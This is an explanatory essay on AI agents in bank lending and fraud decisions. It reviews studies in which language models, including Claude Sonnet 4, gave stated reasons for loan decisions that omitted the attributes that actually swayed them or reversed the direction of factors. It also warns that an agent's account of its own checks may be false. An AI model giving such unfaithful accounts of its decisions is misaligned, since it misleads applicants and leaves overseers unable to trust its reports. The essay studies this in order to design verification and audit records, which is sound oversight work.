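In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on 2,500 invented loan applications and explain their reasoning. They then changed one attribute at a time, such as the applicant's gender, religion or writing style. Several of these changes moved approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, mostly in favour of women and minority applicants, but the attribute seldom appeared among the models' stated reasons.

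In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an overwhelming problem when refusing and as outweighed by good credit when approving. If a lender copied the explanation for the refusal into a letter, the letter would state the ratio correctly but omit what had changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute.

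Models can also be wrong about whether a factor raises or lowers their predictions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether factors would raise, lower or not affect their predictions, then measured the actual effects. The answers were right between 25% and 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The models answered about each factor in general, without an applicant's file, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanations of individual refusals.

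A language model given the correct reasons for a credit score may still misstate them. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the four factors that had most affected a score, including the direction of each effect. In the case they audited, the model's explanation reversed the direction of three. This supports their recommendation to check an explanation after the model has written it, though one case doesn't show how often such errors occur. Software could compare each reason in a draft letter with the recorded effect on the score and stop the letter if they disagree.

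*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a model's explanations of its own decisions as "unverified rationales", and it is sensible for a bank to do the same. If an agent's stated reason for refusing an applicant is her income, the lender can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the case again to see whether the decision changes. The lender should do this several times, since a single different answer might be due to chance, and soon after the decision, before the provider changes the model.

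### Whether more authority requires more evidence

Han argues that a bank needs more evidence as it gives an agent more authority. He expresses the shortfall as

G = max(0, ρ − V)

where ρ is the amount of verification that the agent's authority requires and V is the amount that the bank's retained evidence can provide. The four studies show ways in which V can turn out lower than expected. They don't measure how ρ changes with authority, so that part of the claim rests on argument.

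The argument holds when a person examines the case closely before deciding. An underwriter who has opened the payslips and calculated the nurse's income can explain the refusal from her own notes. If the agent refuses the application on its own, nobody at the lender has considered the case, and the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

Limiting an agent to recommendations works less well when staff follow them without checking. A clerk who always agrees can't explain why a loan was refused beyond what the log records. The lender therefore needs the same record as if the agent had refused the loan itself, even though the agent has less formal authority. An agent that only extracts the income from a payslip can also determine whether the loan is approved, so the lender needs a record of that step too.

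A lender doesn't always need a detailed record of an agent that acts on its own. If the agent only sends reminders about missing documents, a copy of each message and the time it was sent are nearly enough. The amount of evidence should therefore reflect how much the outcome could harm the customer and how much it depends on the agent's work. Since a bank can't know in advance which recommendations its staff will examine properly, it should keep a full record of every proposed refusal or freeze.

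The bank also needs a record when the agent recommends doing nothing. If a customer loses her savings after the agent advised closing an alert, she may reasonably ask what the bank knew at the time.

### What to record for a refused loan and a frozen account

SAFR's audit log covers the request an agent makes and the rules applied to it. To reconstruct a decision, the bank also needs the evidence and software behind the request, and a record of what happened to the customer afterwards. Han recommends keeping the model where possible, along with its settings, the results from its tools, the messages between agents and the cut-offs in force. For the two decisions, a useful record would include the following:

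| | Refused loan | Frozen account |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Copies of the payslips, statements and credit report the agent used | The payment, login details and account history as they stood at the time |
| Facts the agent extracted | Monthly income of €1,400, with the page it came from | New device, and a password change ten minutes before the transfer |
| Rules | The income minimum and version of the lending policy | The conditions for a freeze, and why a hold on the payment wasn't enough |
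| Software | Versions of the models, instructions and tools, with settings and messages between agents | The same, plus the agent's permissions at that moment |
| Human involvement | Who decided, which documents they opened and their own reasons | Who approved or reviewed the freeze, when, and what they checked |
| Outcome | The reasons sent to the applicant, any challenge and any correction | When the freeze began, when the bank told the customer, and when and why it lifted the freeze |

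The bank should keep copies of the evidence the agent used, not just links to it. A credit bureau may correct its file a week after the decision, and the account history will keep growing. If the bank then checks the decision against the new credit file, it may wrongly conclude that the agent misread the old one.

Exact times matter more for a freeze than for a loan refusal. A password change ten minutes before a transfer may justify suspicion, but it can't explain why the agent acted if it came afterwards. The times also show how long the customer couldn't use her money and whether the bank reviewed the freeze promptly.

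The bank's own systems should write the record wherever possible, because the agent's account of its checks may be false. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, but separately, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that a check took place.

A complete log will contain sensitive information, such as payments to a clinic or a trade union, so the bank should limit access to the log and delete it when it is no longer needed. The bank should keep records of suspicious activity reports in a separate system, so that an employee helping a customer with a frozen account can see why the bank froze it but not whether the bank reported the customer.
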